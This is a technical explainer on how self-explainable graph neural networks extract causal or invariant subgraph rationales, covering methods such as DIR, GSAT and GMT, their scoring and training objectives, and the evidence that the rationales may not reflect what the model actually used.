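# Causal and invariant subgraphs as explanations of graph neural network predictions: how they are extracted, scored and found to fail

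## Graphs, rationales and shortcuts: the background

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as its input. Some GNNs first select a small part of the graph, called the rationale, and then predict from that part alone. The rationale is also used as an explanation of the prediction, and the rest of the graph is called the complement. Training methods called "causal" or "invariant" are designed to make the rationale match the part of the graph that determines the correct answer and exclude parts that merely tend to occur alongside it. Such a rationale may not explain the model's own prediction, and the evidence that it does varies in strength.

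### Graph neural networks

A graph G consists of a set of nodes V and a set of edges E, each joining two nodes. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode the atom's element and charge. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph rather than to each node or edge.

The search for new antibiotics is a typical use. The graph is a candidate molecule, and the label records whether it stops bacteria from growing. The review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes a project in which chemists measured the antibiotic activity and human-cell toxicity of 39,312 compounds. GNNs trained on those measurements then predicted both properties for some 12 million more. The researchers also extracted the substructures behind the predictions. A second review,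 *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, reports that these substructures led to a new structural class of compounds that act against methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* and worked in infected mice. The substructures made the predictions useful to chemists because, unlike a score alone, a substructure points to a whole family of molecules.

A GNN computes its prediction by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer of the network into three steps. For a node v with neighbours N(v), the layer computes

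- a message from each neighbour u: m(u,v) = MSG(h(u), h(v), r(u,v))
- an aggregate of those messages: M(v) = AGG({m(u,v) : u in N(v)})
- a new vector for the node: h′(v) = UPDATE(M(v), h(v))

Here h(v) is the vector that represents v before the layer, h′(v) is the vector after it, and r(u,v) is the type of edge between u and v. AGG is often a sum or an average. Training sets the weights inside the functions.

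A chain of three atoms, carbon–carbon–oxygen, shows how repeated layers spread information. Each atom has a single feature, 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon, and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the atom's own. The values start at (0, 0, 1), become (0, 1, 1) after one layer and (1, 2, 2) after two. The first carbon has no bond to the oxygen, yet its value now reflects the oxygen's presence. Real networks use long vectors and learned weights, but there too a node's vector after L layers can depend on everything within L edges of it.

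*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) describes the usual way to get one prediction from many node vectors. Global pooling combines the final node vectors into one vector for the graph, for example by averaging, and a last stage turns that vector into a probability for each class. The loss on a single graph is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over the training graphs, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

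### Post-hoc explainers and self-explainable GNNs

The GNN outputs a probability but doesn't show which atoms mattered. One remedy is a post-hoc explainer, a separate method applied to a trained GNN to look for the part of the input behind a given prediction.

GNNExplainer was an early one. It leaves the network's weights alone and searches for a small subgraph, together with a small set of node features, that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction. Leaving the features aside, and with Y as the predicted label, the objective is to maximise

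MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S)

over subgraphs S up to a chosen size, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the network no longer changes, H(Y) is a constant, and the task reduces to finding a subgraph on which the network is as certain as possible. The number of candidate subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph, so GNNExplainer does not try them all. It gives each edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, tunes the weights by gradient descent and finally discards the edges with low weights. On molecules, Ying and colleagues report, it picked out recognisable chemistry such as NO₂ groups and rings.

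A self-explainable GNN produces the explanation on the way to the prediction. In the notation of Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, the model has the form

f(G) = g(e(G))

The extractor e maps the graph to a subgraph R, the rationale, and the classifier g predicts the label from R alone. The rationale is therefore a step in the computation, whereas a post-hoc explainer has to reconstruct what an already trained network did.

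Selective rationalisation came to graphs from text classification. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) jointly trained one component to pick a few words from a beer review and another to predict the rating from those words alone. Humans did not mark which words to pick for training.

The case for building explanations into a GNN is that post-hoc explanations, which are added later, can misrepresent it. Dai (2021) argues this in *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, on the grounds that such explanations do not come directly from the GNN. The concern is fair, but it does not establish that built-in explanations are any better. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc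 methods. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input. Researchers had treated the weights as explanations by design, and later work cast doubt on them. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) examined the faithfulness of several self-explainable GNNs in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the models and the measures used to judge them.

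### What "causal" refers to

Causal and invariant methods start from an assumption about where the data came from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, write it down as a structural causal model, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to set the value of the second. Four variables appear in it. The graph G consists of two disjoint parts, a causal part C and a spurious part S, and the label Y depends on C alone:

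C → G ← S and C → Y

In a molecule, C might be a functional group that gives the compound its property, and S the carbon structure to which the group is attached. In a sentence turned into a graph, C would be the words that express the sentiment, and S the prepositions and linking words.

The diagram leaves open how C and S relate to each other, and Wu and colleagues consider three possibilities.

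- C and S are independent. Nature, or whoever builds the dataset, draws them separately, and S is useless for predicting the label.
- C influences S. Then C stands behind both S and Y, and the two correlate although neither affects the other.
- A third, unobserved factor E influences both C and S. Suppose a laboratory works on one family of compounds, and the family brings with it both a certain functional group and a certain skeleton. The skeleton will then predict the property in that laboratory's data without contributing to it.

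In all three cases the model requires that

Y ⊥ S | C

which reads "Y is independent of S given C". For anyone who already knows C, learning S adds no information about the label. Without knowledge of C, S may be very informative indeed, and this is how a spurious subgraph can look like a good predictor.

Papers use different diagrams. Zhang and colleagues keep the first two relations, but in their third the causal part influences the label, which influences the spurious part (C → Y → S). The independence condition still holds if C completely determines the label, but it fails if the label has any random element, because S can then contain information about that element that C lacks.

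Some graphs do not fit the scheme, because it needs C and S to be separable pieces. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which each graph contains several copies of one small pattern. The type of pattern is the label, and the spurious feature is the way the copies connect, in a line for one type and in a ring for another. Any subgraph that contains the arrangement also contains parts of the patterns, so the graph cannot be split into one piece with the cause and another with the correlate. They place such cases outside the scope of their method.

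In this literature, "causal" refers to the assumed process that produced the data. C is causal because changing it would change the correct label. The trained model is not one of the four variables, so what causes a particular network to output a particular label is a separate question that depends on the network's weights. If a network has learned to predict a chemical property from a molecule's skeleton, then the skeleton causes the network's output, regardless of what causes the property itself.

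A prediction rule that relies on a spurious subgraph is a shortcut. ERM uses only statistical association, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the real rule when both fit the training data. An environment is a condition under which data are collected, such as one laboratory or one sampling procedure. Under the assumed model, the link from C to Y is the same in every environment, but the link between S and Y can vary. A shortcut that works in the training environment may therefore fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution than the training set. Invariant methods try to identify C by the stability of its link to the label.

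### A worked example: Spurious-Motif

Datasets of real molecules seldom include verified labels for which atoms are causal. Wu and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset, Spurious-Motif, in which the causal part of each graph is known by construction, and used it to test DIR, their own training method. Many later papers on causal and invariant rationales also use Spurious-Motif.

The dataset has 18,000 graphs, split into 9,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. Each graph joins a small planted pattern, the motif, to a larger graph, the base. The motif is a cycle, a house (a square with a triangle on top) or a crane, and its type is the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel and does not affect the label. In the causal model, the motif is C and the base is S. The node features are random numbers, so all the useful information is in the pattern of edges.

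In the training set the three motifs are equally common, but the choice of base depends on the motif, which is the second of the three relations above, with C influencing S. Each motif has one matching base, which it receives with probability b, and it receives each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. The paper's main text and appendix number the bases in different orders, so they give different pairings. The appendix pairs cycle with ladder, house with tree and crane with wheel, which agrees with the paper's opening illustration. The argument does not depend on which pairing is used.

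Set b to 0.9. Of the training graphs that contain a house, 90% have a tree as their base, 5% a ladder and 5% a wheel. Because the motifs are equally common, the same figure holds in the other direction:

P(house | tree) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9

A model that ignores the motif and predicts "house" for every tree, "cycle" for every ladder and "crane" for every wheel is right on 90% of the training graphs. In the test set, Wu and colleagues attach motifs to bases at random, and the same model is right a third of the time, no better than guessing. A model that recognises the motif is right every time in both sets.

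The independence condition holds in this example. Knowing only that the base is a tree raises the probability of the label "house" from a third to 90%, but once the house itself is found, the label is certain and the tree adds no information about it.

The parameter b sets how strongly the base, the shortcut feature, correlates with the label. At b = 1/3 the base carries no information about the label. Wu and colleagues also use values including 0.5 and 0.7, at which the base alone predicts the label correctly in 50% and 70% of the training graphs. Even at 0.9, relying on the base misclassifies roughly 900 of the 9,000 training graphs, and ERM penalises those errors. A model with enough capacity could remove them by learning the motifs or memorising the exceptions. Wu and colleagues argue that a GNN can reach high accuracy without the correct rule and that the link from base to label is much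 easier to learn.

The test graphs are also much bigger than the training graphs, with 88.7 nodes on average against 25.4, because Wu and colleagues included large bases to widen the gap between the two distributions. A drop in test accuracy can therefore come from the broken link between base and motif, the change in size, or both.

### Two questions for a rationale

Suppose a self-explainable GNN, trained on these graphs, correctly classifies a house on a tree and returns the six edges of the house as its rationale. We can judge this explanation by two criteria from the wider interpretability literature, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

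Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the explanation with a reference answer. For text, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, the reference is usually a set of words that human annotators highlighted. For Spurious-Motif, it is the planted motif. The rationale above would score very well on this comparison, which involves only the returned edges and the known motif, not how the model arrived at the word "house".

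Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. The judge has less reason to look further the more sensible the explanation sounds.

A rationale can therefore show which part of the graph determines the label, or which part the model used. A chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule kills bacteria needs the first kind, which is about the data. The second kind is about the network and matters to an auditor who suspects a shortcut. Both kinds pick out the same subgraph if the model predicts from the causal subgraph. They differ for the model that predicts only from the base, because the house determines the label but the model used the tree.

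## How a model selects a subgraph and predicts from it

In the formula f(G) = g(e(G)), the extractor e uses a GNN to turn every node of the input graph into a vector. It then uses those vectors to score the edges or nodes, and the scores determine the rationale. The classifier g processes the rationale with a second GNN, then applies pooling and a final stage to produce the class probabilities, as in an ordinary GNN. Models differ mainly in how they score and select edges or nodes, and the meaning of an edge's score depends on those choices.

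### Selecting a fixed share of the edges

DIR, the method that Wu and colleagues tested on Spurious-Motif, uses a short scoring rule. If the first GNN gives nodes i and j the vectors z(i) and z(j), the edge between them scores

m(i,j) = σ(z(i) · z(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the sigmoid σ maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 3 and a score of 0.95, while (1, 2) and (1, −1) have an inner product of −1 and a score of 0.27. This rule does not use the label, so the scores become useful only through training, which adjusts the first GNN until the selected edges support good predictions.

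DIR then keeps the highest-scoring edges, a fixed share r of the graph's total (for example 40%), and the nodes they connect. The second GNN runs on this subgraph alone, and average pooling and a classifier turn its output into a label. During training, another classifier takes the complement as input, as part of a procedure that swaps complements between graphs, but DIR does not use the complement when it predicts.

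The designer sets the share r, which limits how good a rationale can be. In a Spurious-Motif graph with 30 edges, r = 40% gives a rationale of 12 edges. A house has six edges, so at least half of the rationale must come from the base, however well the extractor finds houses. In a graph with ten edges, the rationale would have four edges, too few for a house.

A fixed size suits molecules even less. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) gives solubility as an example. The groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a cluster of ten carbons, and one molecule can contain several relevant groups far apart. Some models therefore keep the parts that score above a threshold instead of a fixed share, and some score nodes rather than edges.

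### Soft masks, attention and penalties

Selection is also difficult to train. *RISE* (2025) frames the problem as a search for a mask of zeros and ones, one entry per edge, that minimises the prediction loss while keeping at most B edges. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly. With a hard selection, a small change in an edge's score usually leaves the selected set unchanged, until the edge overtakes another and the set changes abruptly.

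A common solution to this is a soft mask like the one in GNNExplainer, which multiplies the messages along each edge by that edge's weight. In a self-explainable GNN, the extractor outputs these weights and is trained together with the classifier.

A graph attention network already produces such weights, because it learns how strongly each node should draw on each neighbour. Some researchers present these weights as an explanation, and *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) examines this practice for teams of robots and other agents. These networks are usually trained on classification loss alone, which does not reward concentrating the weight on a few edges. Miao and colleagues point out that the network learns several weights for every edge, and that it is unclear how to combine them into one. Pooling operators produce a subgraph more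 directly, by scoring nodes inside the network and keeping the highest-scoring ones. But Wu and colleagues note that attention and pooling models both normally minimise the empirical risk, so they can learn a shortcut and return it as the rationale.

A penalty on size makes the weights more selective. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, give the loss of one such model, SMGNN, as

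cross-entropy + β × (sum of edge weights) / (number of edges)

Here β sets the penalty on each unit of weight. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) presented GISST, an early model that learned sparse edge and feature weights during ordinary training. Too strong a penalty removes evidence that the classifier needs. Tai and colleagues varied β for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each random base graph has either a house-shaped motif or a five-node cycle attached. Accuracy was around 95–97% under weak penalties, about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1.

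Size penalties still permit many middling weights. An edge with weight 0.5 is half present, which has no counterpart in a real molecule, and the fractional weights may themselves add something to the input that the original graph did not contain. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) refers to this as the "introduced evidence" problem and notes that nearly binary masks reduce it. An entropy penalty pushes weights in that direction. For a weight p it adds

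H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. Under the two penalties together, an edge that does not help the prediction should end near 0. A reader can then take a low score to mean that the model discards the edge.

### Random masks

Another option is to treat the extractor's score for each edge as the probability p of keeping that edge. Each training pass then draws a random subgraph using these probabilities. The classifier mostly works on real subgraphs, but the random draw blocks the gradient, as a hard selection does.

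The Gumbel-softmax trick gets around the obstacle by separating the randomness from the part that the model learns. Let a be the extractor's raw score for an edge, so that p = σ(a), and let U be a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The edge's weight in this pass is

w = σ((a + ln U − ln(1 − U)) / τ)

The random number U does not depend on the model, and w changes smoothly with a, so gradient descent can adjust a. The weight w exceeds 0.5 with probability p. A lower temperature τ pushes w closer to 0 or 1. For example, with a = 0 and U = 0.7, w is 0.70 at τ = 1 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1. A "straight-through" variant rounds w to 0 or 1 for the prediction but uses the smooth formula for the gradient, so the gradient is approximate.

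### GSAT and the information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues use random masks for a different purpose in Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). Their aim is to limit how much information reaches the classifier, without limiting the number of edges. The principle behind it, the information bottleneck, is to choose the rationale R that maximises

I(R; Y) − β I(R; G)

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards a rationale that is informative about the label Y, and the second charges for everything the rationale reveals about the input graph G.

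An earlier model, IB-subgraph, also followed this principle but selected its subgraph without randomness. R is then a fixed function of G, so I(R; G) equals the entropy of R. This entropy tends to be lower for small subgraphs because there are fewer of them, so the objective again favours small rationales. Adding noise also reduces I(R; G), because a randomly thinned graph contains less information about the original even when it is still large.

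Neither mutual information term is practical to compute, so GSAT optimises a bound on each. The bound on the first term leads to ordinary cross-entropy. For the second, GSAT compares the extractor's keep-probabilities with those of a reference process that keeps every edge with the same probability r, the prior. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and because GSAT draws the edges independently it splits into one term per edge:

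D(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Miao and colleagues use r = 0.7 by default, which gives these values:

| Keep-probability p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty D(p, 0.7) | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The penalty on an edge's probability of being kept is lowest at 0.7, and it is more than three times as large at 0 as at 1. If an edge doesn't affect the classification loss, its probability therefore drifts to 0.7. The probability reaches 1 only if always keeping the edge improves classification, and it approaches 0 only if always removing the edge improves classification enough to offset the larger penalty.

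In GSAT, a score of 0.7 is therefore neutral, whereas under a size penalty it would suggest that an edge has some importance. The evidence is how far an edge's score departs from 0.7. Miao and colleagues accordingly rank the edges and take the top ones as the explanation, up to a limit if the user has one. Later users do much the same. For example, *i-WiViG* (2025), which applies GSAT to graphs made from images, treats the highest-scoring edges as the critical ones. The ranking does not determine how many edges belong to the rationale.

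Before plotting the figures in the GSAT paper, Miao and colleagues rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A graph whose scores run only from 0.69 to 0.75 therefore gets the same range of shading as one whose scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures can hide how little the extractor distinguished between a graph's edges.

The neutral level also lets many edges besides the top-ranked ones reach the classifier. Suppose a 30-edge graph has six house edges with p = 1 and 24 base edges with p = 0.7. On average, about 17 base edges survive each draw, perhaps enough for the classifier to tell a tree from a ladder. The six-edge explanation is then only part of the subgraph behind the prediction.

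At r = 0.5, the setting for two of the datasets, the formula becomes D(p, 0.5) = ln 2 − H(p), which is the entropy penalty with its sign reversed. GSAT therefore penalizes values of p near 0 or 1, whereas GNNExplainer penalizes values near 0.5. Training GSAT moves p toward 0 or 1 only where this lowers the classification loss enough to offset the penalty.

Experiments support this unusual choice, though the size of the benefit depends on the underlying network. Miao and colleagues measured how well the scores separate motif edges from other edges on Spurious-Motif, using the AUC, which is the chance that a random motif edge outranks a random other edge (50% is guessing). With a GNN design called GIN and b = 0.5, full GSAT reached 79.8%, compared with 66.0% without the penalty and 59.6% without the randomness. With PNA, a more expressive design, the figures were 83.3%, 82.0% and 79.7%, so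 most of the performance did not come from the penalty or the randomness. Results were usually best with r between 0.5 and 0.9, and often lower or less stable with values near 0, which push towards sparse subgraphs.

Ranking edges more accurately did not always improve predictions. At b = 0.9, GSAT with PNA separated motif edges from other edges with an AUC of 88.7%, but it classified 57.0% of the test graphs correctly, compared with 61.4% for PNA alone.

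Miao and colleagues also prove that, under one assumption, selecting a graph's causal subgraph maximises the information-bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1. They assume that this subgraph determines the label, up to independent noise, through an invertible function. Invertibility is a demanding condition because it requires each label to correspond to a single subgraph pattern. Their solubility example violates it, since an –OH group and an –NH₂ group can both make a molecule soluble. The theorem also does not show that the causal subgraph is the only maximiser. At β = 0, the objective does not penalise information about the graph, so selecting the whole graph does equally well.

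In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) report that GSAT's published code also departs from the formula by putting the unnormalised scores into the penalty, as its developers acknowledge. Chen, Bian and colleagues used the formula as written and found that the two versions performed about equally well.

### Averaging masks or averaging predictions

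The main subject of that paper is a mismatch in how these models use their probabilities. If the extractor defines a probability for every possible subgraph, then the prediction for G should be the average of the classifier's predictions over those subgraphs:

F(G) = Σ P(R | G) g(R), summed over all subgraphs R

A graph with m edges has 2^m such subgraphs, more than a billion for m = 30. Existing models avoid summing over them by running the classifier once on a soft graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability of being kept. The soft graph is the average of the sampled subgraphs, so these models compute the prediction for the average subgraph instead of the average prediction over subgraphs. The two are equal if the classifier is linear in the edge weights. Chen and colleagues argue that even a GNN without any non-linear functions is not linear in the edge weights once it has more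 than one layer.

A soft mask, which multiplies each message by the edge's keep-probability, can give a different result from the average over sampled subgraphs. Suppose nodes u and v share an edge with keep-probability 0.5, and a two-layer network sends a message from u to v in the first layer and back to u in the second. The soft mask halves the message in each layer, so it returns with weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sampling keeps or removes the edge for both layers together, so the message returns with weight 1 half the time and weight 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5.

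This problem does not arise when a message crosses two different edges, each with probability 0.5. Both edges are present a quarter of the time, and the soft mask also gives 0.25. In a purely linear network, the error comes from paths that reuse an edge. In real networks, the non-linear functions between layers create further differences. GSAT's random draws do not remove the problem, because the weights are still fractional at its temperature of τ = 1. For example, an edge with p = 0.5 receives a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

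Chen and colleagues propose two versions of a remedy, the Graph Multilinear neT (GMT). GMT-lin applies the soft mask in only one layer, so no path includes the same edge weight twice. But the other layers use the unmasked graph, so structure outside the rationale also affects the prediction. GMT-sam samples multiple subgraphs, in which each edge is either fully present or absent, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. After training the extractor this way, Chen and colleagues freeze it and train a new classifier on its output.

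On Spurious-Motif with GIN, they report the following results, all in per cent:

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, GSAT | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| AUC, GMT-lin | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| AUC, GMT-sam | 85.5 | 84.7 | 73.5 |
| Accuracy, GSAT | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| Accuracy, GSAT with new classifier | 46.5 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| Accuracy, GMT-sam with original classifier | 46.9 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
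| Accuracy, GMT-sam with new classifier | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

GMT-sam ranks the motif edges better than GSAT in every column, by 8 to 12 points. Most of its gain in accuracy appears only after the classifier is replaced. Retraining alone cannot explain this gain, because it hardly helps GSAT, so the GMT-sam extractor must also give the classifier more useful input. Averaging over sampled subgraphs improves how the extractor is trained, but in the finished model the new classifier runs once on a soft mask, the kind of input that Chen and colleagues criticise.

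GMT-sam's advantage in AUC also depends on which version of GSAT it is compared with. Miao and colleagues had reported AUCs of 85.6%, 85.6% and 83.6% at the same three values of b for a variant that starts from an already trained GNN. These match or exceed GMT-sam's AUCs. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from separate experiments, but it suggests that starting from a trained GNN can improve the ranking as much as better averaging does. GMT-sam still has clearly higher accuracy than this variant, which reached only 46.6%, 41.3% and 39.7%.

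Even with more accurate averaging, the rationale may not explain the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues later proved that GMT-lin, like GSAT, can reach the lowest possible loss with a rationale that only encodes the label.

### The extractor reads the whole graph

The classifier receives only the rationale, but the extractor's first GNN passes messages across the entire input graph before any selection. An edge's score can therefore depend on surrounding nodes and edges that the extractor then leaves out.

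Tai and colleagues show this dependence by running trained models on the original graph and then, with the same weights, on the resulting rationale. Some edge scores changed in all four models they plotted for BA-2Motifs, mainly those of edges outside the motif, while scores inside the motif stayed stable. The researchers attribute the changes to the mask, which weakens some edges and so alters the messages that nearby nodes receive and the scores computed from those nodes.

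The choice of a rationale can therefore carry information that the rationale's edges do not contain. For example, if every graph in a dataset includes both a triangle and a square, an extractor could select the triangle when the base is a tree and the square otherwise. The classifier would receive no part of the base, but the selected shape would still indicate whether the base was a tree.

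## Swapping the complement: training by intervention

DIR trains its extractor by pairing the rationale of one graph with the complement of another and keeping the rationale's label. If the rationale determines the label, swapping the complement should not change the label. Wu and colleagues describe this swap as an intervention in their causal model, written do(S = s), which removes every arrow into S and sets S to a chosen value s. In Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, a graph with a tree base has a 90% chance of containing a house, because the motif influenced the choice of base. Under do(S = tree), every graph has a tree base while houses, cycles and cranes stay equally common, so the base no longer helps predict the motif.

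Most earlier invariant methods divided the training data into environments, using prior knowledge or inferring the division. DIR creates its own environments, treating each inserted complement as one.

### One training step

For a batch of B graphs, DIR proceeds as follows.

1. The extractor splits each graph into a rationale and a complement.
2. DIR stores the complements in a memory bank. In the published pseudocode, the bank is simply the current batch.
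3. It takes one complement s from the bank and pairs it with every rationale in the batch.
4. One classifier computes a score for each class from the rationale R, and another does the same from s. DIR combines them into a joint prediction, class by class: joint score = score(R) × σ(score(s)), where σ is the sigmoid.
5. It compares the joint predictions with the labels of the graphs that supplied the rationales. The average loss is the risk for s.
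6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for every complement, it updates the model to reduce

mean of the risks + λ × variance of the risks

A GNN encodes the rationale and the inserted complement separately, and DIR combines them only by multiplying their class scores, without building a new graph. The rationale's own classifier therefore gives it the same scores whichever complement DIR inserts, and only the weights on those scores change.

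Some invented numbers show the effect of the weights. Suppose a house rationale scores 2 for house, 1 for cycle and 1 for crane, which gives "house" a probability of 58% and a loss of 0.55. A tree complement that scores 2 for house and −2 for the other classes has sigmoids of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.12. The joint scores become 1.76, 0.12 and 0.12, and the loss falls to 0.33. If a wheel complement points to crane just as strongly, the loss rises to 1.33. (This works for positive scores. Multiplying a negative score by a small factor moves it towards zero and so raises that class.)

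Wu and colleagues argue that these weights help the model learn the motif. When a house sits on a tree, the shortcut gives the right answer, so the loss is small and the example has little influence on training. A house on a wheel has more influence because the shortcut misleads and the loss is large. But this explanation applies only when a rationale is paired with its own complement, which is one pairing in B. The pseudocode pairs every rationale with every complement in the batch, so a house taken from a tree and a house taken from a wheel get the same set of weights.

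### Why the complement has its own loss

The complement's classifier learns from a separate loss, the cross-entropy between its prediction and the label of the complement's original graph. The gradient of this loss updates only that classifier. If it reached the extractor, the extractor would learn to leave evidence about the label in the complement, which is the opposite of its task. Wu and colleagues also stop the main objective from updating the complement's classifier. An inserted complement has no real connection to the rationale's label, so the main objective would tend to make the classifier uninformative, and the classifier would no longer represent the shortcut.

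The complement's classifier, which DIR uses only in training, learned the shortcut on Spurious-Motif. At b = 0.9 its predictions were fairly confident, with an average entropy of 0.53, compared with 1.10 for an even spread over three classes. On the test graphs, where bases and motifs are unrelated, its accuracy was 33.4%, about chance.

The method's aim is harder to reconcile with the result on Graph-SST2, a set of review sentences turned into graphs and labelled positive or negative. The complement's classifier reached 81.1% on the test set, only 2.2 points below the rationale's, so the supposedly non-causal part still contained nearly as much usable evidence about the sentiment. One possible reason is that DIR divides edges and keeps the nodes at both ends, so a word at the boundary belongs to both the rationale and the complement.

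### What the variance term adds

Suppose DIR inserts three complements and compares two candidate models. Candidate A has a risk of 0.20 with each complement, while candidate B has risks of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35.

| | Mean | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 + 0.02λ |

B's variance is (0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20²)/3 = 0.02. The two objectives are equal at λ = 2.5. B scores better below that value, despite its poor result on the third complement, and A scores better above it.

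Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for Spurious-Motif, 0.001 for a set of molecules tested against HIV, 0.0001 for MNIST-75sp (handwritten digits turned into graphs) and 100 for Graph-SST2. At λ = 0.01 the variance adds only 0.0002 to B's objective, so B is clearly preferred. Real risks can vary more than these invented ones, especially early in training, but the penalty was light for three of the four datasets. On all four, accuracy dropped sharply when λ was too large, because the variance then outweighed the mean in the objective.

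To measure the variance term's contribution, Wu and colleagues trained a version with λ = 0. Restoring the term raised test accuracy by an average of 1.57 points on Spurious-Motif and by 2.62 points on MNIST-75sp. The Spurious-Motif gains ranged from 0.67 points at b = 0.7 to 2.75 at b = 0.9. These gains are modest compared with the variation between runs. On MNIST-75sp, the version without the term had a reported spread of 4.17 points. That version also beat ERM by about 3.6 points on Spurious-Motif, so the variance term accounts for only about 30% of DIR's advantage over ERM there. Wu and colleagues credit the rest to the swapping, though the λ = 0 version also differs from ERM in having an extractor.

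The Spurious-Motif results also depend on when training stopped. Wu and colleagues stopped when accuracy no longer improved on a validation set without the spurious link. DIR's training loss needs no environment labels, but this validation set acted as a second environment and helped to favour models that did not rely on the base.

During training, the variance first rises and then falls almost to zero. The rationales' precision against the planted motifs improves quickly during the rise and slowly during the fall, and the rationales at the midpoint already look much like the final ones. Wu and colleagues call the first phase "adaption", in which the extractor finds its rationales, and the second "fitting", in which the classifier learns to use them. The low variance at the end is weak evidence about the rationale, since the variance also vanishes for any model whose risks all approach zero.

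### When the extractor has the split backwards

The theory behind DIR concerns interventions on the true spurious part S, but the algorithm intervenes on the extractor's current estimate of S, which may be wrong. If the extractor has taken the base as the rationale, the motif becomes the complement, and DIR combines the base with motifs from other graphs while keeping the label of the base's original graph.

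The variance may not reveal the mistake. Inserting a house raises the score for "house", which lowers the risk on graphs labelled "house" and raises it on the others. Inserting a cycle does the same for "cycle". If the three classes are equally common and the predictions equally confident, the average risk is the same whichever motif is inserted, so the base looks as stable as the motif would.

The mean does differ. At b = 0.9, the best prediction from the base alone gives the matching motif a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. Its expected loss is

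−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.39

Inserted motifs cannot improve on this because they are unrelated to the label, except in the one pairing per batch that restores the original graph. A motif rationale does determine the label, so it can bring the loss as close to zero as training allows.

| | Motif as rationale | Base as rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Part that DIR swaps | base | motif |
| Lowest possible mean risk | 0 | about 0.39 |
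| Variance of the risks | 0 | 0 |

The motif has the lower objective for every value of λ because its risk is lower. But a self-explainable GNN trained by ERM would also select the motif if optimisation were perfect, since the motif's risk is 0 and the base's is 0.39. Any benefit of DIR on these data must therefore come from steering the model during training away from a shortcut that is easier to learn. The argument also assumes clean labels. With enough label noise, the base can predict better than the motif, and minimising risk then selects the wrong part.

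At b = 1, every house has a tree as its base and every tree has a house attached. The base then predicts the label perfectly, so its lowest possible risk is also 0 and the objective cannot distinguish between the two candidates.

A real intervention could test whether a rationale is causal. A chemist, for example, can move a functional group to another carbon skeleton, synthesise the new molecule and measure its properties. DIR makes no new measurement. It gives the swapped pair the old label, on the assumption that the rationale determines the label. The swap therefore trains a model to behave as if its rationale were causal, but cannot test whether it is.

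### The uniqueness condition

Wu and colleagues' theory contains a similar gap. They prove that the true rule, which predicts the label from C, satisfies the DIR principle by minimising both the mean and the variance of the risks under interventions on S. The proof leaves out the case in which S influences C. An intervention on S would then also change C, and even the true rule's risk might vary.

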